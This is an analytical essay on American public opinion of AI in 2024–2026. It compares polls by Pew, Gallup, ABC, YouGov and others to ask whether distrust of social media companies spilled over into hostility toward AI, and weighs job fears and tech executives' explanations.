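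Perhaps young people only compared AI with social media once chatbots had begun to resemble the apps they grew up with. Their expectations about work, however, changed around the same time as their opinion of AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose from 64% to 71%. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found a rise among young people from 62% to 75% in one year.

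Young adults are now the most hostile group on some survey questions but not others. People over 65 are still slightly more concerned on Pew's measure of concern. Young adults are the most negative about AI's effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of them expected a bad effect over the next 20 years, against 37% of people aged 50 and over. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 65% of under-30s calling AI bad for society compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

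YouGov's survey from February and March 2026 is an exception, finding that 40% of under-30s were negative about AI's effect on society, a slightly smaller share than in any older group. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and such panels can be especially unreliable about the young. *No matter how you ask* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Pew and Gallup are more reliable on how opinion of AI varies by age.

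### How negative are Americans now?

Roser compared five recent American surveys, all with random samples, and in every one more people were negative about AI than positive. The surveys were by Pew, Gallup, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, Quinnipiac University (by telephone) and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The table adds Pew's February survey and uses Annenberg's spring figures, from *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, instead of the summer figures Roser used. In the summer survey, 39% expected a negative effect. Annenberg's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) calls that statistically unchanged from the spring, even though opposition to data centers had jumped in the meantime.

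| Survey, 2026 | Adults | Question about AI | Positive | Negative | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 5,119 | Effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg, February–March | 1,330 | Effect on the US over 10 years | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More good or more harm | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More good or more harm | 9% | 39% | 52% |
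| Pew, June | 3,488 | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 52% | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | 1% |

The share of positive answers about AI ranges from 9% in Gallup's poll to 42% in ABC's, mostly because some pollsters offer a middle answer and others don't. Gallup offers one, and over half of respondents choose it. Almost nobody in the ABC poll ended up in the middle, and its positive share was 33 points higher than Gallup's and its negative share 18 points higher. If the two samples are comparable, about two in three of the people in the middle lean towards approval when they have to choose. This estimate is rough because the polls also differed in wording and month.

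The ABC poll supports the claim that most Americans think AI is bad for society, but Gallup's does not. A safer summary is that enthusiasm is rare, mild approval is fairly common, and strong feelings are mostly hostile. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

People agree more about the pace of AI development. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll was by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was developing too quickly.

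Democrats are now more hostile to AI than Republicans. They were more likely to say that AI is moving too fast (76% against 54%, according to Labow) and that it is bad for society (63% against 47% in the ABC poll). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Pew found a gap of only seven points.

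In the first years of the techlash, Republicans turned against the technology companies earlier and more sharply than Democrats. If that anger had carried over to AI in proportion, Republicans would be the more hostile party today. Instead, the party gap on AI looks more like today's gap in confidence in large technology companies, where Democrats are also more negative. Attitudes to AI and to the companies may well be connected, but through what people think of the industry now rather than what angered them in 2018.

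### AI beside social media and the internet

A few surveys ask about AI and social media together, which avoids comparing answers to different questions. YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the effects of several technologies on society and on their own lives. Its panel is opt-in, but that matters less here because the same people rated every technology. The net figure is the percentage who rated the effect positive minus the percentage who rated it negative.

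| Technology | Society: positive | Society: negative | Society: net | Own life: positive | Own life: negative | Own life: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet | 66% | 16% | +50 | 72% | 8% | +64 |
| Television | 57% | 15% | +42 | 55% | 9% | +46 |
| AI | 29% | 44% | −15 | 30% | 26% | +4 |
| Social media | 26% | 53% | −27 | 35% | 30% | +5 |

People's views of AI are much closer to their views of social media than to their views of the internet. Nearly the same share call AI (23%) and social media (24%) *very* negative for society, and most of the difference between the two is that more people are mildly negative about social media.

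Respondents to other surveys also rated AI about the same as social media or higher. In polling by the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, net ratings were +8 for AI, +7 for social media and +66 for the internet. AI had a larger lead over social media in the American Family Survey, which asked 3,000 adults in August 2025 about effects on families. Deseret News (2025) reports that 22% rated AI positive and 21% negative, compared with 15% and 34% for social media. At least half chose neither answer for each. The survey took place three months after Gallup's low point, so opinion of AI may have been more favorable than usual.

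Similar ratings are what carry-over would produce, but the totals don't even show whether the same people dislike both.

Public opinion of AI has been much worse in its early years than opinion of the internet or social media was in theirs. In 1999, about six years after the first popular web browser, roughly seven in ten Americans told Pew that the internet had been a change for the better. In December 2009, about three years after Facebook opened to the general public, around a third of Americans told Pew that social networking sites had been a change for the better and around a fifth said a change for the worse, while many thought they had made little difference. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 9% of respondents told Gallup that AI does more good than harm, and 39% said it does more harm than good.

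The older questions asked only about changes so far, whereas many people answering a question about AI are probably thinking of the future. Americans were also in an unusually good mood in 1999. But respondents to the 2009 Pew survey rated the decade the worst in 50 years and still gave social networking more good marks than bad, so general gloom probably doesn't fully explain AI's poor start.

The best argument for carry-over in these comparisons is that people had already lived through Facebook when AI arrived, while Facebook had the advantage of a public without that experience. But AI also arrived with far more public warning about what it might do, some of it from the people building it.

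### More use, less approval

AI use has still grown quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that about a quarter used them every day. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. Pew changed the question slightly in 2026, but hardly enough to explain such a large increase. Young adults, whose opinion of AI has worsened the most, are also among its heaviest users.

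Gallup calls a similar pattern across countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more worried about the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

If people think AI helps them but harms everyone else, there isn't much of a paradox. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. Pew found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought they hurt it. In YouGov's figures, AI's net rating is 19 points better for people's own lives than for society. The gap is 14 points for the internet and 32 for social media.

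As with Facebook, some of this use is not entirely by choice. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not people want them. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, some of them presumably because a manager or competitor does. The pressure is less social than it was with Facebook, though, because someone who gives up ChatGPT mainly loses time and may fall behind colleagues who still use it.

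Becoming familiar with AI doesn't seem to reassure people much. Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, yet opinion of it got worse. Heavy users are only a little more relaxed than others. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 63% of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who didn't use it.

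Social media also gained users while its reputation fell, but this similarity is weak evidence that anger at social media has carried over to AI. The same thing could happen with any technology that people find useful themselves but see as bad for people in general, even in a country that had never had a techlash.

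## Do people who distrust technology companies also distrust AI?

People who distrust technology companies tend to see more risk in AI. The link is moderate, and distrust of government explains only a small part of it. It's less clear whether they also want to restrict AI, because results differ between survey questions about slowing, banning and regulating it. The link is weak evidence that anger at social media has carried over to AI, since most survey questions are about AI companies or the technology industry in general, not social media.

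### Facebook and AI in 2018

For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, two months after Zuckerberg testified before Congress about Cambridge Analytica. Each respondent rated how much confidence they had in five organisations, from a list of 15, to develop AI in the public's best interests.

Respondents had the least confidence in Facebook. More than four in ten had no confidence in it at all, whereas 44% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" as a group. University researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) ranked highest. The Cambridge Analytica scandal can't have been the only reason for Facebook's low rating, because Facebook had already done much worse than the other organisations in a pilot survey in July 2017.

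People were already judging Facebook as an AI developer by its record years before it had a popular chatbot. But Zhang and Dafoe found no sign that distrust of companies made people oppose AI itself. They measured support for developing AI on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), and the coefficient on trust in companies was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. This surprised them, because people who trust the institutions behind genetically modified food and nanotechnology tend to be more accepting of those technologies.

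The result is weak evidence. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. They also used universities and non-profits as a reference group, so the coefficient may only mean that trust in companies predicts support no better than trust in those institutions does. And many people had no firm view of AI in 2018: 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and another 10% didn't know.

### Slowing AI down

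*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023, after ChatGPT's release. People who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. The correlation between trust and support was −0.41 for slowing development and −0.26 for a ban, where 0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect inverse one.

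The researchers then used regression to compare people who were alike in other ways, including age, politics and how often they came across AI. The table shows how much support for each policy changed, in standard deviations, when an attitude rose by one standard deviation. Half the columns also adjust for perceived risk, which is how strongly people agreed that AI might harm them, other Americans or future generations, or cause human extinction.

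| Attitude | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, adjusted for risk | Banning advanced AI | Banning advanced AI, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government on AI | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

Adjusting for perceived risk halves the coefficient linking trust in companies to support for slowing AI, and leaves no significant link between trust and support for bans. Distrust of the companies may make AI seem more dangerous, and that danger may make people want restrictions. If so, the adjusted coefficient of −0.14 understates the effect of distrust, because the adjustment removes part of it. But the figures fit the reverse explanation equally well, in which people who already think AI is dangerous conclude that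 the companies building it are reckless. Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test causation with these data.

General distrust doesn't explain the result well. People who trusted governments were less keen to slow AI overall, but this was because they also tended to trust AI companies. Among people who trusted the companies equally, those who trusted governments more were slightly keener to slow AI, presumably because they expected regulation to work. Someone who distrusts every institution therefore has reasons both to support and to oppose slowing AI. When the researchers replaced their broad measure of trust in government with a single question about trust, the coefficient linking trust in companies to support for slowing AI shrank only from −0.27 to −0.21.

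A bigger problem is how the survey measured trust in AI companies. One of the three questions asked whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Someone could answer no because they think advanced AI is hard to control, without having a complaint against any company. Another question asked whether the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, put safety over profits. That is closer to the complaints of the techlash, but it's still about AI. So part of the correlation probably comes from measuring the same opinion about AI twice.

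### Wanting regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by asking people how much confidence they had in technology companies, without mentioning AI in the question. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States.

The main measure of opinion was how strongly people agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "AI requires regulation". Trust in technology companies made little difference to their answers. People with high trust scored 0.133 points higher than people with low trust, but the standard error was 0.080, so the true difference could be zero. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.634 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity.

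People who distrusted the companies were not the keenest on regulating AI, but this is not evidence against carry-over, because wanting AI regulated is different from disliking it. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also had the highest average support for regulating it. People who thought AI was neither a risk nor an opportunity wanted regulation less than the optimists did. Many people who like AI presumably want it regulated to make it safer, just as people who like flying want aircraft inspected.

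Party differences in the United States support this reading. Democrats are considerably more hostile to AI than Republicans on most measures, but the two parties are close on strict regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want AI strictly regulated.

Trust in technology companies had more to do with who people thought should write the rules. In an experiment within the survey, Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of proposed regulations with randomly varied features. People with little trust in technology companies more strongly preferred rules from government authorities to rules from technology firms, but the preference was small overall. Among Americans, a proposal was about 3 percentage points less likely to be chosen if the rules came from technology firms instead of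 the government, and about 17 points more likely if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The small effect of who wrote the rules doesn't show that Americans trust technology firms, since many of them distrust the government too.

In the survey, people with more confidence in technology companies tended to see AI as less of a risk (a correlation of −0.37). Confidence in government had a weaker correlation with perceived risk (−0.26), and people who trusted one institution tended to trust the other (0.44). These three figures imply a correlation of −0.29 between trust in technology companies and perceived risk when trust in government is held constant, but only −0.12 between trust in government and perceived risk when trust in technology companies is held constant. People who think AI is risky therefore seem to distrust technology companies specifically, and not just institutions in general.

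Controlling for trust in government only partly accounts for general distrust, because government is only one institution. The correlations also pool all seven countries, so some of the link may come from differences between countries. People answered the question about technology companies after comparing nine pairs of AI regulations, so many of them were probably thinking about AI companies.

### Experience, innovation and trust in other people

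Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about other attitudes that might predict opinions of AI. They asked whether "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should have the freedom to innovate while planning for AI's side effects, but they didn't ask whether people trusted technology companies.

Each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.38 points more support for developing AI, also on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust in science went with 0.22 points more support, and people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher. Use is not necessarily the strongest predictor, because the 0.86 figure appears to compare users with non-users, whereas the other two are for a single step on a long scale. The model's predicted difference between people who strongly disagreed and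 people who strongly agreed about Silicon Valley is about 2.3 points (6 × 0.38).

The Silicon Valley question mentions AI, so people who dislike AI have a reason to disagree with it whatever they think of the industry. The question about science may be more relevant to the techlash than it sounds. Respondents were asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones, and someone disappointed by social media might well choose the second answer without distrusting scientists.

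The result for use is also hard to interpret, because trying ChatGPT may reassure people, or people who like AI may be more willing to try it. If familiarity does reassure them, it may not be because they learn much. Rutgers found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all Americans. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with an average of 48% for everyone. A proper test of whether people use trust as a shortcut would need to measure their actual knowledge rather than how much they think they know.

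Distrust of other people has little to do with opinions of AI. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) surveyed 8,551 Americans, 11 a day from April 2024 to May 2026. On a scale from −3 to 3, support for further AI development averaged 1.11 among people who thought that most people can be trusted and 0.89 among those who thought you can't be too careful. Support varied far more with willingness to take risks, rising about 0.2 points with each step on a scale from 0 to 10. General distrust of people therefore can't explain much of the hostility to AI, although someone who trusts their neighbours may still distrust every institution.

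### Do AI companies have the reputation of social media companies?

AI companies have better reputations than Meta, which suggests that anger at social media has not spread to the whole industry. The polling firm Harris and the news site Axios rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) gives these scores for that year.

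| Company | Best known for | Reputation score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | 81.2 |
| Alphabet | Google | 77.6 |
| Microsoft | Software | 77.5 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 71.8 |
| ByteDance | TikTok | 60.7 |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | 59.6 |
| X | The former Twitter | 58.8 |

The scores measure overall reputation, not trust with AI, so they don't fully support the headline. OpenAI is the most useful comparison because people have many reasons to like Microsoft that are unrelated to AI. OpenAI scored 12 points higher than Meta, although its score had fallen 5.8 points in a year, one of the largest drops on the list. Alphabet also owns YouTube, one of the world's largest platforms, so running a platform evidently doesn't ruin a company's reputation if people know it mainly for something else.

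Meta already had chatbots in Facebook and Instagram by then, but they did little for its standing. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reports the ranking's conclusion that Meta "isn't being given credit" for its AI yet. All this suggests that the techlash stayed focused on particular companies more than it spread through the industry. It may well make people suspicious of Meta's AI while doing much less harm to ChatGPT.

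Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) has more direct evidence because the polling firm asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and −23 for social media. The order fits the reputation scores, but the differences are small. News organisations (−22) scored about as low as social media, and respondents gave positive ratings only to themselves, their families and their friends.

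That looks like general distrust, but technology companies also do badly in a survey where other institutions do well. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 47% of Americans trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 67% for banks, 66% for schools and 58% for the military. The results may differ because YouGov asked about technology in general, and people are comfortable with their bank's website but not with the idea of the bank using AI.

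Many people don't know which companies make AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, only 23% of respondents answered all three quiz questions correctly. One question asked them to pick the AI developer from a list of Anthropic, the shipping company Maersk, the mining company Rio Tinto and the insurer Allianz, and the other two were about face recognition and deepfakes.

Awareness also varies by gender. Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy found that men were 25.5 percentage points more likely than women to be aware of Nvidia. The gap was about 12 points for Anthropic and 8.5 points for OpenAI. People who have never heard of Anthropic may judge it by their opinion of the technology industry, so being little known might not protect a new company from existing distrust of the industry.

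### The party gap over OpenAI

OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), which also reports widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. OpenAI ranked 68th overall in both years, according to the Washington Times (2026), so its overall rank did not reflect the growing gap between the parties.

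The techlash can't easily explain this, because Republicans had the stronger grievance against Meta and Twitter in 2021. It seems more likely that opinions of these companies now depend partly on how close the companies are to the Trump administration. Opinions of AI changed at about the same time. Palm and colleagues found no significant party difference in support for AI in May 2024, and Jones found that Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump's re-election.

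Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point, whereas Democrats rated most other AI companies lower than Republicans did. Anthropic entered the ranking in 2026, in 15th place. Early that year, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute may have improved its standing with Democrats. Its high rank may also reflect who has heard of it, because Anthropic has been widely known for only a short time and Harris starts by asking a national sample, 6,226 people for the Axios (2026) list, which companies come to mind.

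Partisanship makes the correlations harder to interpret. If Democrats dislike both OpenAI and AI because they associate both with Trump, distrust of technology companies will correlate with hostility to AI even if anger at social media plays no part. The 2023 AIMS study is less affected because it adjusted for political views and took place before the parties diverged.

### The power of technology companies

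Americans' complaints about the size of technology companies now extend to AI. In July 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,275 adults for the Little Tech Association, a group of about 200 smaller technology companies. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that 71% thought technology companies had too much power and 2% thought they had too little. Fewer than one in five trusted the largest companies to manage the development and use of AI.

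The association had an interest in these results because its members would benefit from tougher treatment of their larger rivals. But other pollsters have found similar attitudes. A Fox News poll found that voters now see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government, although very conservative voters still worry more about government.

Distrust was general among nearly half of the people in the July poll, who didn't trust any of the listed institutions to manage AI, including small businesses, Congress and the Trump administration. Just over half trusted at least one institution, but fewer than a fifth trusted the largest technology companies, so at least three in ten adults trusted someone to manage AI but not those companies. A substantial minority therefore objects to the industry in particular.

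People who think technology companies have too much power don't necessarily dislike AI. In the same poll, 72% had used AI in the past three months, and more than three in five of those users said the experience had been positive. Many of those satisfied users must also think the companies have too much power. They may be happy to use AI and still want different companies in charge of it, or stronger competition law, which 67% supported and 4% opposed. This suggests that distrust of the industry may affect what people want done about AI companies more than what they think of AI.

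### How much the correlations can explain

None of these surveys interviewed the same people twice, so they can't show which attitude came first. Chris Anderson, one of the pollsters behind the Fox News survey, thinks voters are "reevaluating where power resides" as AI enters daily life. If that's right, AI has contributed to the industry's bad reputation, and recent polls will overstate how much the techlash has hurt public opinion of AI.

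The correlations give a rough estimate of how large carry-over could be if distrust of technology companies caused the whole link. Trust in those companies has a correlation of −0.37 with seeing AI as a risk. If both attitudes follow a bell curve and people are divided at the midpoint of each, about 62% of the less trusting half would be in the half that sees more risk in AI, compared with 38% of the more trusting half. That 24-point gap is close to the 25 points in the invented example earlier.

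In Pew's polls, the share of people with positive views of technology companies fell by 21 percentage points between 2015 and 2019. If the techlash moved that many people from the more trusting half to the less trusting half, it would have raised the share who see AI as especially risky by about 5 points (0.21 × the 24-point gap between the halves). The correlation of −0.29, which adjusts for trust in government, implies a gap of about 19 points and an increase of about 4 points.

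These figures could be too low, because single survey questions measure attitudes imprecisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. But they probably overstate how much people's own distrust of technology companies has affected their views of AI. Some of the link must come from partisanship, from general distrust that trust in government doesn't capture, and from people who distrust the companies because of AI. Even 5 points would be only about a tenth of the 52% of Americans who told Pew in 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

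## What else explains hostility to AI?

Fear for jobs best explains why American opinion of AI worsened in 2026, and why it worsened most among young adults. It explains less well why so many people were already uneasy about AI. When pollsters ask for reasons, people mention jobs less often than damage to thinking, relationships and the truth, which are also common complaints about social media. Executives and commentators offer other explanations, many of which serve their own interests.

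### Blaming social media

According to a spring 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, thinks AI's unpopularity has three causes: anger at social media companies, negative press coverage, and "doomers", people who dwell on the worst that AI could do. He blames none of it on OpenAI, and the anger at social media is largely the fault of Meta, a competitor. Lehane may still be right, but he offered no evidence for his claim about social media.

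Russell Brandom, the AI editor of the news site TechCrunch, made a fuller argument in August 2026 in response to an essay by Mark Zuckerberg. *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, the month before, Meta had launched an advertising campaign that used nostalgia to promote AI. Zuckerberg then published the 6,500-word essay, "The Future Is for Everyone". He promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", a very capable AI agent working on its user's behalf, and argued that the biggest danger was letting a government or a few companies control AI. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also announced a fund for American communities, with an initial $1 billion, hoping to calm opposition to data centers.

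Brandom thought the essay was bad for the industry. He wrote, in a passage quoted in The Week's *Meta*, that harm done by Facebook was "one of the central reasons" for public anxiety about AI. As evidence he cited a survey in which 64% of Americans thought social media had harmed democracy, according to Common Dreams (2026). The survey confirms that social media is unpopular, but not that it made anyone anxious about AI.

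The reception of the essay is better evidence for a narrower claim, that Zuckerberg's record hurts Meta's AI. In Bloomberg, Dave Lee told readers not to believe Zuckerberg because he had changed his mind too often, for example by banning Trump from Facebook and later attending his inauguration. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until 2025, doubted Zuckerberg's promise of free AI because services paid for by advertising have a history of spreading scams and hateful content. This is a clear example of learned expectation, since Austin expects the same business model to have the same results.

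But these critics held Facebook's past against Meta, not against AI in general. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) even contrasted Zuckerberg with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both worried in public about the dangers of AI during the 2010s. Facebook's record made Meta's rivals look better by comparison. The critics may not be typical of the public either. Fortune (2026) described executives' essays as part of a closed loop of founders, investors and the reporters who cover them. Even within that loop, Adam Thierer of National Review welcomed Zuckerberg's optimism.

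### A crisis of trust

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different explanation a few days after Zuckerberg's essay. He wrote on X that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect all three of planning some new way to cheat them. He thinks the causes go back decades and that AI is only the latest case. If he is right, people would have been suspicious of AI even without Facebook.

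A CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 fits this account fairly well. More than two-thirds didn't trust Zuckerberg to expand the use of AI responsibly, but Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds also distrusted Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. None of those three made his name in social media. Zuckerberg may still have been trusted much less than the others, since "more than two-thirds" covers a wide range. Some respondents had probably never heard of Huang or Amodei and were judging them as unfamiliar rich executives.

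General distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people who see more risk in AI tend to distrust technology companies even when they trust government as much as others do. Amodei's account of distrust building up over decades might explain why AI started with a poor reputation, but not why young people's opinion of it got so much worse in a single year.

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman names five causes: fear stirred up by AI companies themselves, pressure to use AI, data centers, lost trust in technology companies, and resentment of their rich owners. He attributes the lost trust partly to the harm done by social media and partly to "enshittification", the way online services get worse once people depend on them. He also writes that goodwill towards the industry had evaporated by 2022, which is too strong, since about half of Americans still told Pew that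 technology companies had a positive effect.

Krugman's account is the most plausible of these because hostility this widespread is unlikely to have one cause. But he doesn't rank his five causes, and a list that long could explain almost any poll result. To tell which causes matter most, it helps to know what reasons people give and which of their worries changed when their opinion of AI did.

### The reasons people give

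In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults and asked them to explain their view of AI's risks and benefits in their own words. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high. New Space Economy (2025) gives Pew's breakdown of their main reasons:

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share of those who did |
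|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Misinformation | 18% |
| Loss of human control over AI | 17% |
| Misuse, such as scams and hacking | 11% |
| Job losses | 9% |

None of these reasons is about the record of technology companies, but the top two closely resemble complaints about phones and social media. People whose expectations of AI came from social media would probably give them. A Fox News poll from April 2026 provides similar evidence. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, Balara (2026) reports that voters rated AI's effect on privacy worst, with 63% saying it hurts and 13% saying it helps. Jobs came second, at 56% and 21%. Privacy was also the main grievance in the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

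Still, someone who sees a teenager hand in an essay written by ChatGPT has an obvious reason to worry about thinking skills, whatever they think of Instagram. Some fears are also older than social media. Eileen Yam, who works on these surveys at Pew, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* (1984) or *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

Surveys that ask people for their reasons probably can't rule out carry-over, because people don't always know where their attitudes came from. Few would write "because of Facebook" even if Facebook had made them more suspicious of AI. The answers also depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Only 9% of the people who saw high risks gave job losses as their main reason, yet most Americans say they expect job losses when pollsters ask about them directly.

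### Jobs and the turn in 2026

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to Gallup. Opinion of AI worsened over the same year. The Pew Research Center surveys, in which Pew asked about jobs over the next 20 years, are better evidence that expectations of job losses and opinion of AI are connected, because they cover a longer period and show the changes by age.

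| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | 39% | 55% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | 47% | 51% | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | 56% | 47% | −9 |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its concern about AI grew. This is only suggestive, because with four groups the rankings on the two changes would match by chance about one time in 24. Disliking AI may also lead people to expect job losses, since people who turn against something tend to expect the worst of it.

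Job fears explain the changes better than they explain how concerned each group is. People aged 50 to 64 are about as likely as the young to expect job losses, but they are the least concerned about AI. People over 65 are the most concerned, although they are the least likely to expect job losses and most of them don't work. Job fears also don't explain why Gallup's figures improved after 2023. From 2023 to 2025, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share expecting fewer jobs fell by only two.

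Young people have some reason to be afraid. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes payroll data on 4.6 million workers. A team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson released the data in mid-2026. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year, while exposed jobs across all ages had shrunk by only 0.2%.

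AI may not be the main reason young graduates struggle to find work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes much of the recent rise in their unemployment to remote work, and Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) notes that employers have become less willing to train inexperienced staff. Whether AI is to blame hardly matters for public opinion, though, because a graduate who gets no interviews and keeps reading that AI is replacing junior staff will probably blame it anyway.

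Opinion began to turn against AI before some of the events that people use to explain the change. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. In April 2026, Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs in one day, and The Next Web (2026) says both companies explained the cuts by their investment in AI. The layoffs may have added to the hostility that Gallup found in May, but they can't have started it. Platformer also mentions price rises, which it links to data centers using up the world's supply of memory chips. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox console by $100 to $150 for this reason, but it did so in late June, after Gallup had finished its survey.

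Something besides jobs must have contributed to young adults' worsening opinion of AI. Their opinion had already begun to worsen by May 2025, when only 62% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 73% nationally. They became as worried about jobs as everyone else only the following year.

### The executives' own warnings

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* and Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, both repeat the prediction without "entry-level", which makes it about half of all white-collar jobs.

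Several of Amodei's critics blame such warnings for AI's unpopularity. On a podcast in August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker accused him of fuelling the public's negative view of AI and, with it, opposition to data centers. The podcast's co-host David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange, which prompted Amodei's post about trust. Altman had already called Amodei's warnings "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

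Everyone in this argument has an interest in how the hostility is explained. If warnings caused it, executives can remedy it by sounding more optimistic, and Baker and Sacks can treat public demands for regulation as a product of Anthropic's marketing. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers. Amodei would rather not be the reason people dislike his industry, and blaming a distrust that goes back decades spares him most of the responsibility. He does accept some, writing that AI companies' failure to deliver on their promises is "totally on us", but this is a fairly comfortable admission because it implies that AI will eventually deliver.

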